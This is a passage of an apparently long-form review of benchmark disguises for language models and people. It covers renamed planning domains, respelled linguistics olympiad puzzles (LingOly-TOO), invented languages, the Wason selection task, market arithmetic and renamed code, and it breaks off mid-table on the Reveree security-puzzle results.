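Valmeekam and colleagues took the 2023 results to mean that models rely on the meanings of words when they should use the rules. This matters to anyone who wants to replace a classical planner with a language model, because a classical planner finds the same plans whatever names are used. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) argues on these grounds for tests with the words replaced. Passing them shows a robustness that ordinary benchmarks can't show. The paper does not, however, recommend evaluating planning entirely separately from the meaning of language.

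The other reading is that the disguise removes information that real planning tasks supply. A delivery schedule refers to trucks and packages, and a planner can use the fact that a package travels with the truck it is in. The rules already imply everything the names convey, but the names save the solver from having to work it out, and someone who ignored them would be planning badly.

An experiment with GPT-4o supports this second reading. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) had GPT-4o write programs to solve whole domains, some of them retold as different but meaningful stories. The programs did about as well on the retold domains as on the originals in all but one case. When the names carried no information, GPT-4o struggled. If it had been relying on the original wording, the new stories should have lowered its performance too. The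 gardening words that QwQ-32B failed on were also meaningful, but planting and pruning have little to do with the rules for moving blocks. A new story whose words suit the rules is therefore a better disguise for detecting memorisation than either words like "attack" and "feast" or random strings.

The gap between plain and disguised scores has shrunk, though unevenly. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 solved none of the disguised tasks, and GPT-5 solved 26% fewer tasks when they were disguised. Among the Gemini models, the loss went from 12% to 13% and then to 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the plain tasks and 64% of the disguised ones, so the small gap isn't a result of the test being too easy.

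On the first reading, the smaller gap means that dependence on word meaning was a weakness of particular models, not of language models in general. The 2023 conclusion about pattern matching may have been right about GPT-4, but it does not apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the second reading, the smaller gap shows that the missing information was never essential. Stronger models can recover it from the rules, so the disguise increasingly makes them reason for longer instead of making them answer incorrectly. If these models have enough tokens, the choice of version matters less. For weaker models, or when tokens are limited, the two versions can still give very different scores.

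Some of the narrowing could also come from training on disguised problems. Disguised Blocksworld problems have been public for years, and developers can train models on more of them. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes training data in which the share of examples with arbitrary symbols in place of names rises from none to all. A model trained like this might do well on renamed planning problems without being any better at handling unfamiliar words elsewhere. Corrêa and colleagues used new tasks in existing domains, so their results can't rule this out. Ruling it out would require domains with unpublished rules, each written once with meaningful names and once without.

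## Linguistics puzzles in scrambled spelling

A planning problem states its rules, so a solver who is unsure what "attack" does can check the prompt. A linguistics olympiad puzzle instead gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out enough of the grammar to translate new ones. One puzzle on a UK Government BEIS web page is about Beja, a language of north-east Africa. In it, "kil'oob kiidbil" means "He is not collecting a shell" and "yam kitdibil" means "She is not collecting water", which suggests that the verb changes with who is collecting.

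These puzzles are supposed to require no knowledge of the language, but a model that knows Welsh can solve a Welsh puzzle by translating. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *LingOly-TOO* by changing the spelling of the puzzle language and leaving the English alone. They took 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and made up to six disguised versions of each. The benchmark has 6,995 sub-questions, including 1,005 in the original spelling.

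### Scrambling a language without breaking it

Swapping letters at random would ruin many of the puzzles. One puzzle is about the Turkish suffix meaning "without", whose vowel depends on the last vowel of the word it attaches to. It is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. The two vowels in each pair are pronounced with the same lip shape and the tongue similarly far forward or back. The table shows a careful and a careless way of scrambling the vowels (the real disguises change consonants too).

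| Meaning | Turkish | Pairs kept together | Pairs broken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a house | evsiz | ovsuz | uvsöz |
| Without salt | tuzsuz | tüzsüz | tezsez |
| Without milk | sütsüz | sıtsız | satsaz |
| Without blood | kansız | kensiz | künsoz |

Suppose the puzzle then asks for "without an eye", and the word for eye is "göz". No example has ö as its last vowel, but a solver who notices that ö is pronounced much like ü can work out "gözsüz". The careful version allows the same reasoning. In the careless version, "göz" becomes "giz" and the answer is "gizsaz", which nobody could work out from the examples.

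Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote rules for each puzzle by hand. Some letters can be exchanged freely, some must move in pairs or groups, and some must stay as they are. In a Somali puzzle, for example, t becomes d after throat consonants such as q, c and x, so those consonants can only be exchanged with one another, while t and d stay fixed.

They also kept the original spelling of words that solvers are meant to recognise from English. A Swedish puzzle asks which adjective is related to an English one with the same meaning. The answer is the word for "little", and respelling it would have made the question impossible. The disguise stops solvers from using knowledge of the puzzle language but still lets them use some knowledge that any English speaker would have.

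### What the disguise did to scores

The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems. GPT-5 had the best score on the disguised ones, 0.48, with 0.81 on the easiest level and about 0.31 on the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 when it reasoned at length before answering and 0.30 when it did not.

An answer had to match the official one exactly. This avoided giving credit for copying most of a word from the puzzle, but a model that found the right rule and miscopied one letter also got no credit. Miscopying is presumably more likely when the words are unfamiliar.

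Khouja and colleagues also calculated a stricter score that counts only the worst result across all versions of each question. GPT-5's score dropped to 0.29, which they take as evidence that its reasoning is brittle. However, the worst of several results is always lower than their average unless the results are all the same. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each version right would get all six disguised versions right only 53% of the time. The strict score would also keep falling if the researchers added more versions. Running one version six times would show how much of the drop comes from ordinary inconsistency.

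The fall varied a lot between languages. It was 59 points for the Japanese and Finnish problems and 57 for the Italian one, while some versions of the Navajo and Tadaksahak problems were easier for models than the originals. Among the harder problems, the fall tended to be larger for languages with more speakers. We would expect this if models were relying on knowledge of the language, since widely spoken languages usually appear more often in training data.

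These scores probably understate what current models can do. In *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, yongzx (2025) concluded that it could not. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the unpublished problems from the 2026 olympiad, and members of the official jury marked the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, which would have placed it fourth among the contestants, and the lowest score to earn a gold medal was 70. The problems were in their original spelling, so the result doesn't measure how much disguising them would lower the score of such a strong model.

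### Taking away the evidence

If a model can answer a puzzle without seeing the example sentences, it must be guessing or using something it already knew. Khouja and colleagues removed the examples and tested two models.

| Model | Original, no examples | Disguised, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Some of these answers were lucky guesses at a digit, a letter, or yes or no. On the remaining 72% of questions, GPT-4o scored 0.07 on the originals and 0.01 on the disguised versions. For instance, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh without any examples to learn from.

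So the disguise blocks a real shortcut. But the test can't show whether GPT-4o knew Welsh or remembered the puzzle, and the 6-point difference may understate how much prior knowledge helps. A model that knows a little of a language might be unable to answer without examples but find them much easier to interpret. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes a finer version of this test, which deletes individual examples and records which questions depend on them.

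Sánchez and colleagues tried a milder change, removing the language's name and background information about it. The scores of seven models fell by an average of 2.6 points. The change was not statistically significant for any single model, and two models did better without the information. The researchers also gave nine models multiple-choice questions about the five languages. Models that knew more tended to solve more of the olympiad problems, but the correlation was weak (0.38). Claude Opus 4.8 identified real words of the languages only 52.5% of the time (guessing would give 25%), compared with 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Claude was much better at solving the problems. Background knowledge seems to matter much less with rare languages and new problems than it did for Italian or Japanese.

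### Problems that nobody had published

Khouja and colleagues obtained five problems from the 2025 UK olympiad before they appeared online, so none of the four models they tested could have memorised them.

| Model | Original | Disguised | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.15 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.09 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning at length) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 5 |
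| o3-mini (high effort) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 2 |

On average, the disguise lowered the score from 0.19 to 0.13, or by about a third. The best score on the main benchmark fell by about a fifth. If memorised answers had caused most of that fall, the fall on new problems should have been much smaller. More likely, the disguised text was harder to read, or it kept the model from using background knowledge, which can help even on a new puzzle if the model knows the language.

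Five problems are too few to rule out that memorisation contributed, and they were harder than most of the benchmark. A proper difference-in-differences estimate would need results from the same four models on published problems of similar difficulty and on many more unpublished problems.

### Words that break into fragments

Scrambled spelling could also cause trouble because of how models process text. A tokeniser first divides the text into tokens, giving common strings of letters their own token. Scrambling a familiar word may therefore turn a single token into several fragments that rarely appeared together in the model's training data.

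To test this, Khouja and colleagues changed how Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, received the puzzle language. In one condition they put a dash between every two letters, and in another they made every character a separate token.

| How the model received the words | Original | Disguised | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tokens | 0.087 | 0.050 | 3.7 |
| Dashes between letters | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.6 |
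| One token per character | 0.053 | 0.035 | 1.8 |

Neither change improved the scores on the disguised problems, and Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokenisation alone doesn't explain the fall. But with dashes, the gap between original and disguised problems nearly disappeared. That could be because the original spelling helps partly by forming familiar tokens, or because dashes make a known language harder to recognise. The model gets fewer than one answer in ten right, so the experiment can't really distinguish between these explanations.

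In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how tokenisation affects performance on ordinary text by feeding three small models 20 benchmarks one character at a time. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 91% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 79% and OLMo-2-7B kept 62%. The models that started with higher scores lost less, so tokenisation is probably a minor problem for the strongest models. Single characters even helped Llama with some tasks that involve parts of words, such as counting letters. Linguistics puzzles also often involve parts of words.

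Tokenisation could also explain the large falls in Italian and Finnish. Words from widely spoken languages are more likely to have their own tokens, so scrambling their spelling changes their tokenisation more. Words in a language like Navajo are probably split into several tokens even before scrambling. This makes the link between a language's number of speakers and the size of the fall weaker evidence of lost background knowledge.

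Difficulty reading the text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Khouja and colleagues gave four models written guidance on how to solve two of the disguised puzzles, the average score rose from 0.66 to 0.76, so at least some of the models' errors must have come from failing to find the rules.

### The same puzzles given to people

Two International Linguistics Olympiad medallists checked disguised puzzles and confirmed that the same reasoning solved them. One thought the unfamiliar look made the puzzles slightly harder, and the other thought it made no difference. Both found the new spellings disorienting because they knew the originals.

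To better estimate the added difficulty, Khouja and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 172 university graduates who spoke only English. Each person spent 30 to 45 minutes on one of six easy puzzles, in either the original or the disguised spelling. The researchers had reworded the instructions and changed some of the words to make the published solutions harder to find. The table compares the participants' results with the average change for models.

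| Puzzle language | People, original (%) | People, disguised (%) | Change for people (points) | Change for models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warlpiri | 39.9 | 44.6 | +4.8 | -19.0 |
| Umbrian | 18.7 | 11.5 | -7.1 | -11.3 |
| Kabyle | 27.7 | 12.0 | -15.7 | -4.4 |
| Tariana | 7.1 | 0.0 | -7.1 | -10.0 |
| Ligurian | 22.9 | 24.8 | +1.9 | -27.8 |
| Amele | 15.0 | 3.3 | -11.7 | -4.5 |
| All | 21.7 | 16.0 | -5.7 | -12.8 |

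The disguise lowered people's scores by 5.7 points, or 5.8 after adjusting for which puzzle each person received. The standard error was 3.1, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 12 points. The adjusted result falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.059), although a one-sided test based on ranks gives p = 0.041.

The puzzles were also too hard for many participants. Guessing would have scored about 9%, and only half of the participants did better than that on their puzzle. People with disguised puzzles seem to have spent less time on them, so some of the fall may be due to discouragement.

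The paper gives two different figures for models. In the main text, the average model's score on these six problems falls by 8.6 points, from 0.45 to 0.37, and reasoning models' scores fall by less, "on par with humans (5.8%)". The appendix, the source of the table, gives a fall from 27.8% to 15.0%, perhaps because it leaves out some newer and stronger models.

Whether the disguise was harder on models than on people depends on which figures are used. In the main text, the models' score fell by 8.6 points from 45%, which reduces their odds of a right answer by about 30%. The people's score fell from 21.7% to 16.0%, which reduces their odds by about 31%, so on these figures the disguise was about as hard on people as on models. On the appendix's figures, the models' odds fell by 54%, so the disguise was much harder on models than on people.

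The disguise hurt models most on Ligurian, a relative of Italian, and Warlpiri, the two puzzles where people did slightly better with it. Across the six puzzles, the correlation between the change in models' scores and the change in people's scores is about -0.9. This suggests that the models' losses had a different cause from people's. For Ligurian, a plausible cause is that the disguise kept models from using their knowledge of Italian. But only about 14 people took each version of a puzzle, and models had more points to lose on the two puzzles where they did best.

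Khouja and colleagues call the disguised score "a clearer measure of true reasoning capabilities". It is certainly less affected by knowledge of the language. But the people in the trial had almost no such knowledge, and their scores probably still fell when the problems were disguised. The researchers accept in the appendix that exposure to a language may not explain the whole fall in models' scores.

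The best score on the full benchmark fell by 11 points, from 0.59 to 0.48. If the new spelling lowered models' scores as much as it lowered people's, it would account for about half of that drop, though the uncertainty in the trial allows anything from none of it to all of it. The original score therefore probably overstates reasoning ability, and the disguised score probably understates it. The original score is the better measure of how well a model can work with Italian or Welsh, because knowing the language is part of that ability.

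### Languages invented for the test

Another way to prevent a model from using what it knows about a language is to invent a new language. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to several models without giving examples of correct output. They wanted to know whether the models could follow rules that go against the usual patterns of text. "Stochastic parrot" is a common phrase for the view that they can't.

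In the simplest task, the prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. When GPT-4o was told to ignore them and write an ordinary story, they typically made up 0.2% of the letter pairs in its output. When it was told that they were the building blocks of a new language and asked to write a story in it, they made up 57%. So GPT-4o was responding to the instruction, not just repeating the listed pairs.

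The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems. In one task, the ending -qw marks the past tense in the first system and the future tense in the second, and about 15 such rules apply at once. Qwen3-32B sometimes produced a perfect translation when it reasoned at length. A second translation task had about 17 rules, and its answers were mainly numbers and punctuation marks that did not appear in the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen's typical answer scored 0.65 and GPT-4o's scored 0.06. Typical answers from two openly available models, OLMo and Llama, scored 0.

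Unfamiliar symbols may have hurt performance more than the number of rules did. Most models did worse at writing a story in rare letter pairs, which involves one main rule, than at a task with two or three rules that kept ordinary English words. The absence of typical English predicted poor performance better than any other single task feature that Zimmerman and colleagues compared. They describe this analysis as exploratory because it covers only a few tasks, each scored in its own way.

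Zimmerman and colleagues point out that the same models, or closely related ones, score highly on established benchmarks. GPT-4, for example, got 92% on GSM8K. They think the most likely explanation for the contrast is that some of those benchmarks lack construct validity, because nobody has shown that doing well on them requires the ability they are meant to test. They cite GSM-Symbolic in support, although its re-analysis found no reliable fall in scores for most models.

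Zimmerman and colleagues' own results suggest another explanation for the low scores on the invented languages. Models may do badly mainly because the answers contain no familiar words. If so, the scores partly reflect construct-irrelevant difficulty and are weak evidence about whether GSM8K measures mathematical reasoning. Zimmerman and colleagues do not recommend their tasks as new benchmarks. They want evaluators to test models in the setting where people will use them, which will rarely involve writing in punctuation marks.

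## How people do on familiar and abstract versions of one problem

The people in Khouja and colleagues' trial knew almost nothing about the puzzle languages, so they had little knowledge that the new spelling could stop them from using. With most problems, people do know something about the subject. An abstract version may then show how well they reason without that knowledge, or it may require a skill they rarely use. Psychologists have argued for decades about which it does, mainly over a puzzle with four cards.

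### Four cards and a rule

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in 1966. Solvers see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K doesn't matter because the rule doesn't cover consonants, and the 4 doesn't matter because any letter can go with an even number. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that only 5 of the first 128 students to try the puzzle got it right. 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose only A. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) reports that very few people gave the right answer even after Wason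 tried explaining, with examples, that the rule doesn't work in reverse.

In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox of the University of Florida asked people to imagine they were police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 21. According to the magazine Nautilus, 75% of people solved this version of the puzzle. The table pairs typical cards from this version with Wason's.

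| What the card shows | Letters and numbers | Drinking age | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "if" part is true | A | Beer | Yes |
| The "if" part is false | K | Soda | No |
| The "then" part is true | 4 | 25 | No |
| The "then" part is false | 7 | 16 | Yes |

The 4% and 75% come from different groups of people, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the content matters. Wason and Shapiro (1971), in *Natural and Contrived Experience in a Reasoning Problem*, compared realistic and abstract versions directly, with 16 students in each group. Ten solved the realistic version and two solved the abstract one, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. In another experiment, giving students experience of the puzzle's logical structure beforehand mostly didn't help.

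### Why the bar is easier

One explanation is that people remember similar cases. They have seen or heard about underage drinkers, so they already know what breaking the rule looks like. This would be background knowledge and not memorisation, since they had not seen the puzzle itself. *Psychology Classics* (2012) describes a 1972 experiment in which British people did well with a rule about stamps, at a time when unsealed letters cost less to send. Griggs and Cox found no such benefit with American students, who presumably had no memories of such a rule.

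The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak thought that people were using more general knowledge of how permission works. If you must meet a condition before doing something, the only people who can have broken the rule are those who have done it and those who haven't met the condition. Checking those two groups means picking the right two cards, and it doesn't require any formal logic. Cheng and Holyoak tested this in 1985 with a rule that had no concrete content: to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. People did better with this rule than with an arbitrary one, even though they had no memories of action A to draw on.

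Jackson and Griggs replied in 1990 that the presentation explained the result. The cards stated the negatives explicitly, as in "has not fulfilled precondition P", and the instructions encouraged people to look for violations. When Jackson and Griggs changed the card to "has fulfilled precondition Q", the advantage disappeared. But *Evoking the Permission Schema* (Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak, 1993) points out that the new wording changes the problem. Someone who has fulfilled Q may have fulfilled P as well, so there is no logical reason to check that card, and people who left it alone were reasoning correctly.

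Kroger and colleagues then ran the comparison that Jackson and Griggs had left out. They gave people an arbitrary rule with explicit negatives and instructions to look for violations. This help did not improve performance, though it made a large difference with the abstract permission rule. So neither memory of particular cases nor helpful wording can fully explain the results.

Recognising the kind of situation, then, seems to help people even when the details are unfamiliar. Similarly, GPT-4o's planning programs did about as well in most domains after researchers retold those domains as different but meaningful stories. A disguise that replaces the nouns but keeps the kind of situation recognisable may therefore add much less difficulty than one that makes everything arbitrary.

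The realistic version may also change the logic of the task. In the bar, the law is already in force and the solver has to find people who have broken it. An underage drinker breaks the law but doesn't make it untrue. With the letters and numbers, the rule is a claim that could be false.

People's choices also depend on whose side they take. Suppose a shop offers free parking to anyone who spends £50. A customer who suspects the shop of cheating would check people who spent £50 and people who had to pay for parking. A manager who suspects the customers would check people who spent less and people who parked free. The manager's choices match the two cards that count as wrong in Wason's puzzle. Holyoak and Cheng (1995), in *Pragmatic Reasoning With a Point of View*, report that several researchers had produced reversals of this kind and argue that their own theory of permission rules can explain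 them.

If people in the bar version are looking for cheats, their success doesn't show that only the letters and numbers kept them from solving the card version. The renamed planning problems avoid this difficulty because only the words change. An evaluator who rewrites a whole story can't be sure that nothing else has changed.

### Sums at the market and at school

Studies of arithmetic can keep the calculation the same and change the setting. *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) reported on five children aged 9 to 15 who sold goods in the streets and markets of Recife, Brazil. The researchers posed as customers and asked questions such as the price of several coconuts. Within a week, they gave each child a formal test with the same numbers and operations.

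| Type of question | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Sales at the market | 98.2 |
| Word problems | 73.7 |
| Sums without any context | 36.8 |

The formal test always came last, so any benefit from practice should have raised its scores. At the market, the children worked in their heads and usually multiplied by repeated addition. On paper, they tried to follow school routines and often confused the one for addition with the one for multiplication.

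Five children is a very small sample, and a child who sells coconuts every day may simply remember what four of them cost. The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo and their colleagues dealt with both problems in a much larger study in India, which *Nature* published in 2025. Their researchers posed as shoppers and bought odd quantities, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees. The seller had to add 16 and 21, then give 163 rupees in change from a 200-rupee note. According to The Hechinger Report, the researchers chose these quantities so that remembered prices wouldn't be enough. This is the same disguise as changing the numbers in a GSM8K problem, except that the setting remained a real market.

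In Kolkata, 201 working children got between 95% and 98% of market transactions right by their second try, according to MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills*. On a national mathematics test, only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number. A second study, of 400 working children in Delhi, had similar results. It also included 200 pupils from 17 Delhi schools who did not work in markets. With pencil, paper and no time limit, 96% of these pupils could solve typical market problems, but only 60% could do so with the same materials and unlimited time when the researchers acted out a market.

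A third study compared both groups on the same tasks.

| Task | Working children (% right) | Pupils without jobs (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Market transaction, with limited time and no pencil or paper | 85 | 10 |
| Division and subtraction, with pencil and paper | 45 | 59 |
| Word problem about a boy buying two vegetables, with no aids | About 33 | Under 1 |

The working children did better on the market transaction, while the other pupils did better on the written sums. If one task were just a harder test of the same ability, the same group should have done better on both, so the tasks must depend partly on different skills. The working children seem to have been good at rounding. For example, they could work out 43 times 11 as 430 plus 43. The other pupils were better at written methods, though Banerjee thinks they had learned the procedure without understanding it. The researchers did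 not assign children to jobs, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from working in a market.

Familiar content was not enough to make a problem easy. Only a third of the working children solved the word problem about shopping for vegetables, a task they did well in real life. The sums may have been a little harder, but reading or hearing about somebody else's shopping is also different from serving a customer.

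The pupils without jobs found the concrete version harder than the abstract one. This suggests that a version of a problem is hard when it differs from what the solver has practised, whether or not it is abstract. Language models have read a great deal of school mathematics, so GSM8K may be closer to the pupils' written sums than to the market problems. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to treat GSM8K as the natural version of the task just because its questions mention everyday things such as robes.

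### The same effect in language models

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), the earlier version of the 2024 paper, compared people with five models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. It used newly written problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

The easiest problems required completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". People and models mostly chose the logical ending, and the content made no significant difference to accuracy. The next task was judging whether arguments were valid. One example is "All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors." This is invalid, because the professors who read may not be students. People spot the same mistake less often when the conclusion is "some students write essays", because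 they already believe it.

All the models, like the people, were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. The main error was accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. Worked examples improved the models' accuracy a little but didn't remove the effect.

Lampinen and colleagues also used Wason's puzzle, with everyone choosing exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Overall, people did no better than chance. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance when the rule was realistic but not when it was arbitrary. Realistic rules gave a significant advantage to people and to three of the five models, and a marginal one to the other two.

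Since the problems were new, a model can evidently do worse on an abstract version without having memorised the familiar one. The models may have picked up the habit from human mistakes in their training data, or they may have learned what is usually true because this helps them predict text, most of which describes believable things. Their errors on the cards also differed somewhat from people's. People tended to pick the two cards that matched the rule, like A and 4, while models did this less and more often picked a card like K.

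These models are now several generations old. More recently, *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* used a modified version of the card puzzle in English, Hebrew and Russian to look for confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence that agrees with a rule. Wason had explained his participants' errors this way. The planning experiments are more informative about how content affects newer models. New names hurt GPT-5's performance much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in those experiments. The original card puzzle would be a poor test for either model because its answer appears in so many textbooks and web pages.

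### Whether knowledge is part of reasoning

On one view, to reason is to apply rules that hold whatever the content. If X is bigger than Y, then Y is smaller than X, even if X is a puddle and Y is a sea. A solver who accepts the inference only for believable examples hasn't grasped the rule. On this view, knowledge is a confound, and a disguise that removes it gives a better measure of reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues made essentially this argument about GPT-4 in 2023. The view has some merit, since people often need reasoning most when a case is unlike anything they know.

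On the opposing view, skilled reasoning consists partly of using knowledge. Most situations are familiar and believable, so someone who lets knowledge guide their inferences will usually reach the right answer faster. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that, in both people and models, abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree and depend on content. If so, a test that prevents the use of knowledge fails to measure part of the ability, a problem called construct underrepresentation.

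Mathematicians' results on the card puzzle support the second view. Lampinen and colleagues cite research in which both mathematics students and academic mathematicians got less than half of the arbitrary versions right. Academic mathematicians can clearly reason about "if" statements, so a low score doesn't show that someone lacks that ability. People with more mathematical education do tend to score higher, so the puzzle probably measures something related to logical skill, but not very well.

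The arguments about students and professors support the opposite conclusion. Accepting an invalid argument because you like its conclusion is a mistake on either view, and a test can't detect that mistake if knowledge always leads to the right answer. So knowledge can be part of the ability when it helps a solver see what follows from the premises, and a confound when the solver uses it instead of checking the argument. A test of reasoning needs some problems in which knowledge and reasoning lead to different answers.

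An evaluator can claim different things from a pair of scores depending on which view they take, as the table shows. Both columns assume that the disguise hasn't changed the problem or made it harder to read.

| A model's scores | If reasoning excludes knowledge | If reasoning includes knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| High on both versions | It reasons well | It reasons well about subjects like those in the test |
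| High on the original, low on the disguised version | The original score overstates its reasoning | It reasons well where it has relevant knowledge, and less well elsewhere |
| Low on the original, high on the disguised version | It can reason, but its knowledge misleads it | It can't combine the rules with what it knows |

### What an artificial test can show

An artificial test can be useful even if nobody will ever face a task like it. *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook, replied to critics who dismissed laboratory experiments because the results might not generalise to real life. Mook argued that many experiments aren't meant to generalise. They can show what is possible, even if it rarely happens, or test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory.

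Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on planning tasks written with random strings is evidence of the kind Mook defends. It shows that a language model can plan without meaningful names, even though real delivery schedules aren't written that way. GPT-4's score dropped almost to zero when the words changed, which is evidence against the theory that it planned by applying the stated rules regardless of wording. But the drop doesn't show that GPT-4 had no ability to plan, and it isn't an estimate of how well GPT-4 would have planned real deliveries.

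Mook adds that artificial conditions can sometimes make a generalisation more convincing. A model that solves a problem without the help of familiar words should presumably also solve it with that help. But this reasoning can go wrong. The Indian pupils without jobs did better than the working children on bare sums, yet it would have been badly wrong to infer that they would also do better at a market stall.

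Brunswik would have objected to that inference. He accused psychologists of a double standard because they sampled people carefully but generalised freely from whatever conditions they had set up in the laboratory (Brunswik Society, 2022). His criticism is compatible with Mook's defence, which covers experiments that aren't meant to support claims about everyday performance. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model will do well in an accounts department has to sample the department's tasks, and neither GSM8K nor a version of it with invented words such as "florps" is such a sample.

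## Programming tasks with changed names and descriptions

Programming is one of the few kinds of work that evaluators can take test problems from directly, because many software projects publish their code, bug reports and fixes. AI developers also train models on this material, so programming problems need disguising too. Code is unusually well suited to disguise, because renaming a program's variables and functions doesn't change what it does, and evaluators can confirm this by running its tests.

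### Why names matter in code

This function adds up a bill after a discount:

```python
def total_owed(prices, discount):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price * (1 - discount)
    return total
```

Here it is with new names:

```python
def f1(a, b):
    c = 0
    for d in a:
        c += d * (1 - b)
    return c
```

Given prices of 60 and 40 and a discount of 0.1, both versions return 90. If the programmer had typed a plus sign instead of the minus, the mistake would be easy to spot in the first version, because a discount should lower a price, but in the second `1 + b` looks as reasonable as `1 - b`. Renamed code may no longer show what the program is for, whereas a renamed planning problem still includes every rule the solver needs.

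In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked four models to summarise programs before and after renaming, and GPT-4o marked the summaries out of 100. Some programs came from ClassEval, where names are long and descriptive. Others were solutions to programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, where the typical variable name has two characters.

| Model | ClassEval, original names | ClassEval, renamed | LiveCodeBench, original names | LiveCodeBench, renamed |
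|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Renaming lowered scores by an average of 19 points on ClassEval and about 3 on LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o's summary of one ClassEval program identified it as a Minesweeper game, but after renaming, the summary only described the code line by line. A summary should explain a program's purpose, which descriptive names often state, so much of the drop on ClassEval probably comes from losing that information.

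Renaming also reduced models' accuracy at predicting a program's output, from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench, even though the names shouldn't matter for this task. Le and colleagues conclude that names help models retrieve memorised patterns. This is plausible for LiveCodeBench, where the original names conveyed little meaning. But the new names may also have made the code harder to follow. The four kinds of renaming include strings of lookalike characters, medical terms such as "adrenaline_fd", and false descriptions such as "compute_max" for a function that adds. Renaming programs that no model has seen would show how much of the fall comes from the new names.

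### Sudden falls as a sign of memorisation

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks, changing the problems by increasing amounts. Their theory is that performance on a memorised problem drops suddenly after a small change, while performance that comes from understanding declines slowly. For tasks described in English, they reworded the description more and more heavily. For tasks that start from code, they gave random names to more and more of the variables. They defined a model's sensitivity on a problem as the largest fall in performance between one level of change and the next.

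Most models had sensitivities below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks, but StarCoder reached about 0.8 on APPS. StarCoder's training data included material from APPS, so the method seems to have detected real exposure. The training data also included material from CodeContests, another of the benchmarks, but StarCoder's sensitivity there was much lower, so the method can evidently miss exposure too.

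Sensitivity was also low on two benchmarks that researchers often suspect of having leaked. It was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security fixes. Djiré and colleagues think the models may have learned general patterns from this material, and may have seen some items so often that they can still recall them after small changes. A model that does badly at every level will also have low sensitivity, because its performance has little room to fall.

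High sensitivity is just as hard to interpret. It was 0.4 to 0.7 when models had to write tests for existing code, and Djiré and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of the task. They acknowledge that high sensitivity can come from gaps in a model's knowledge rather than memorisation. Chance also inflates the measure, because it takes the largest of several drops and each level has only three answers per run.

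Djiré and colleagues found that summarising code was among the tasks least sensitive to renaming. This seems to contradict the results for ClassEval, but they renamed only variables, and a program's purpose is usually clearer from the names of its classes and functions.

Repeating a test can lower a model's score even if changes to the test have no effect. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave models security puzzles that required finding a hidden string in a compiled program. Three models then retried the puzzles they had already solved, with either a new title or a reworded description. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost.

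| Model | picoCTF, new title | picoCTF, reworded | NYU-CTF, new title | NYU-CTF, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
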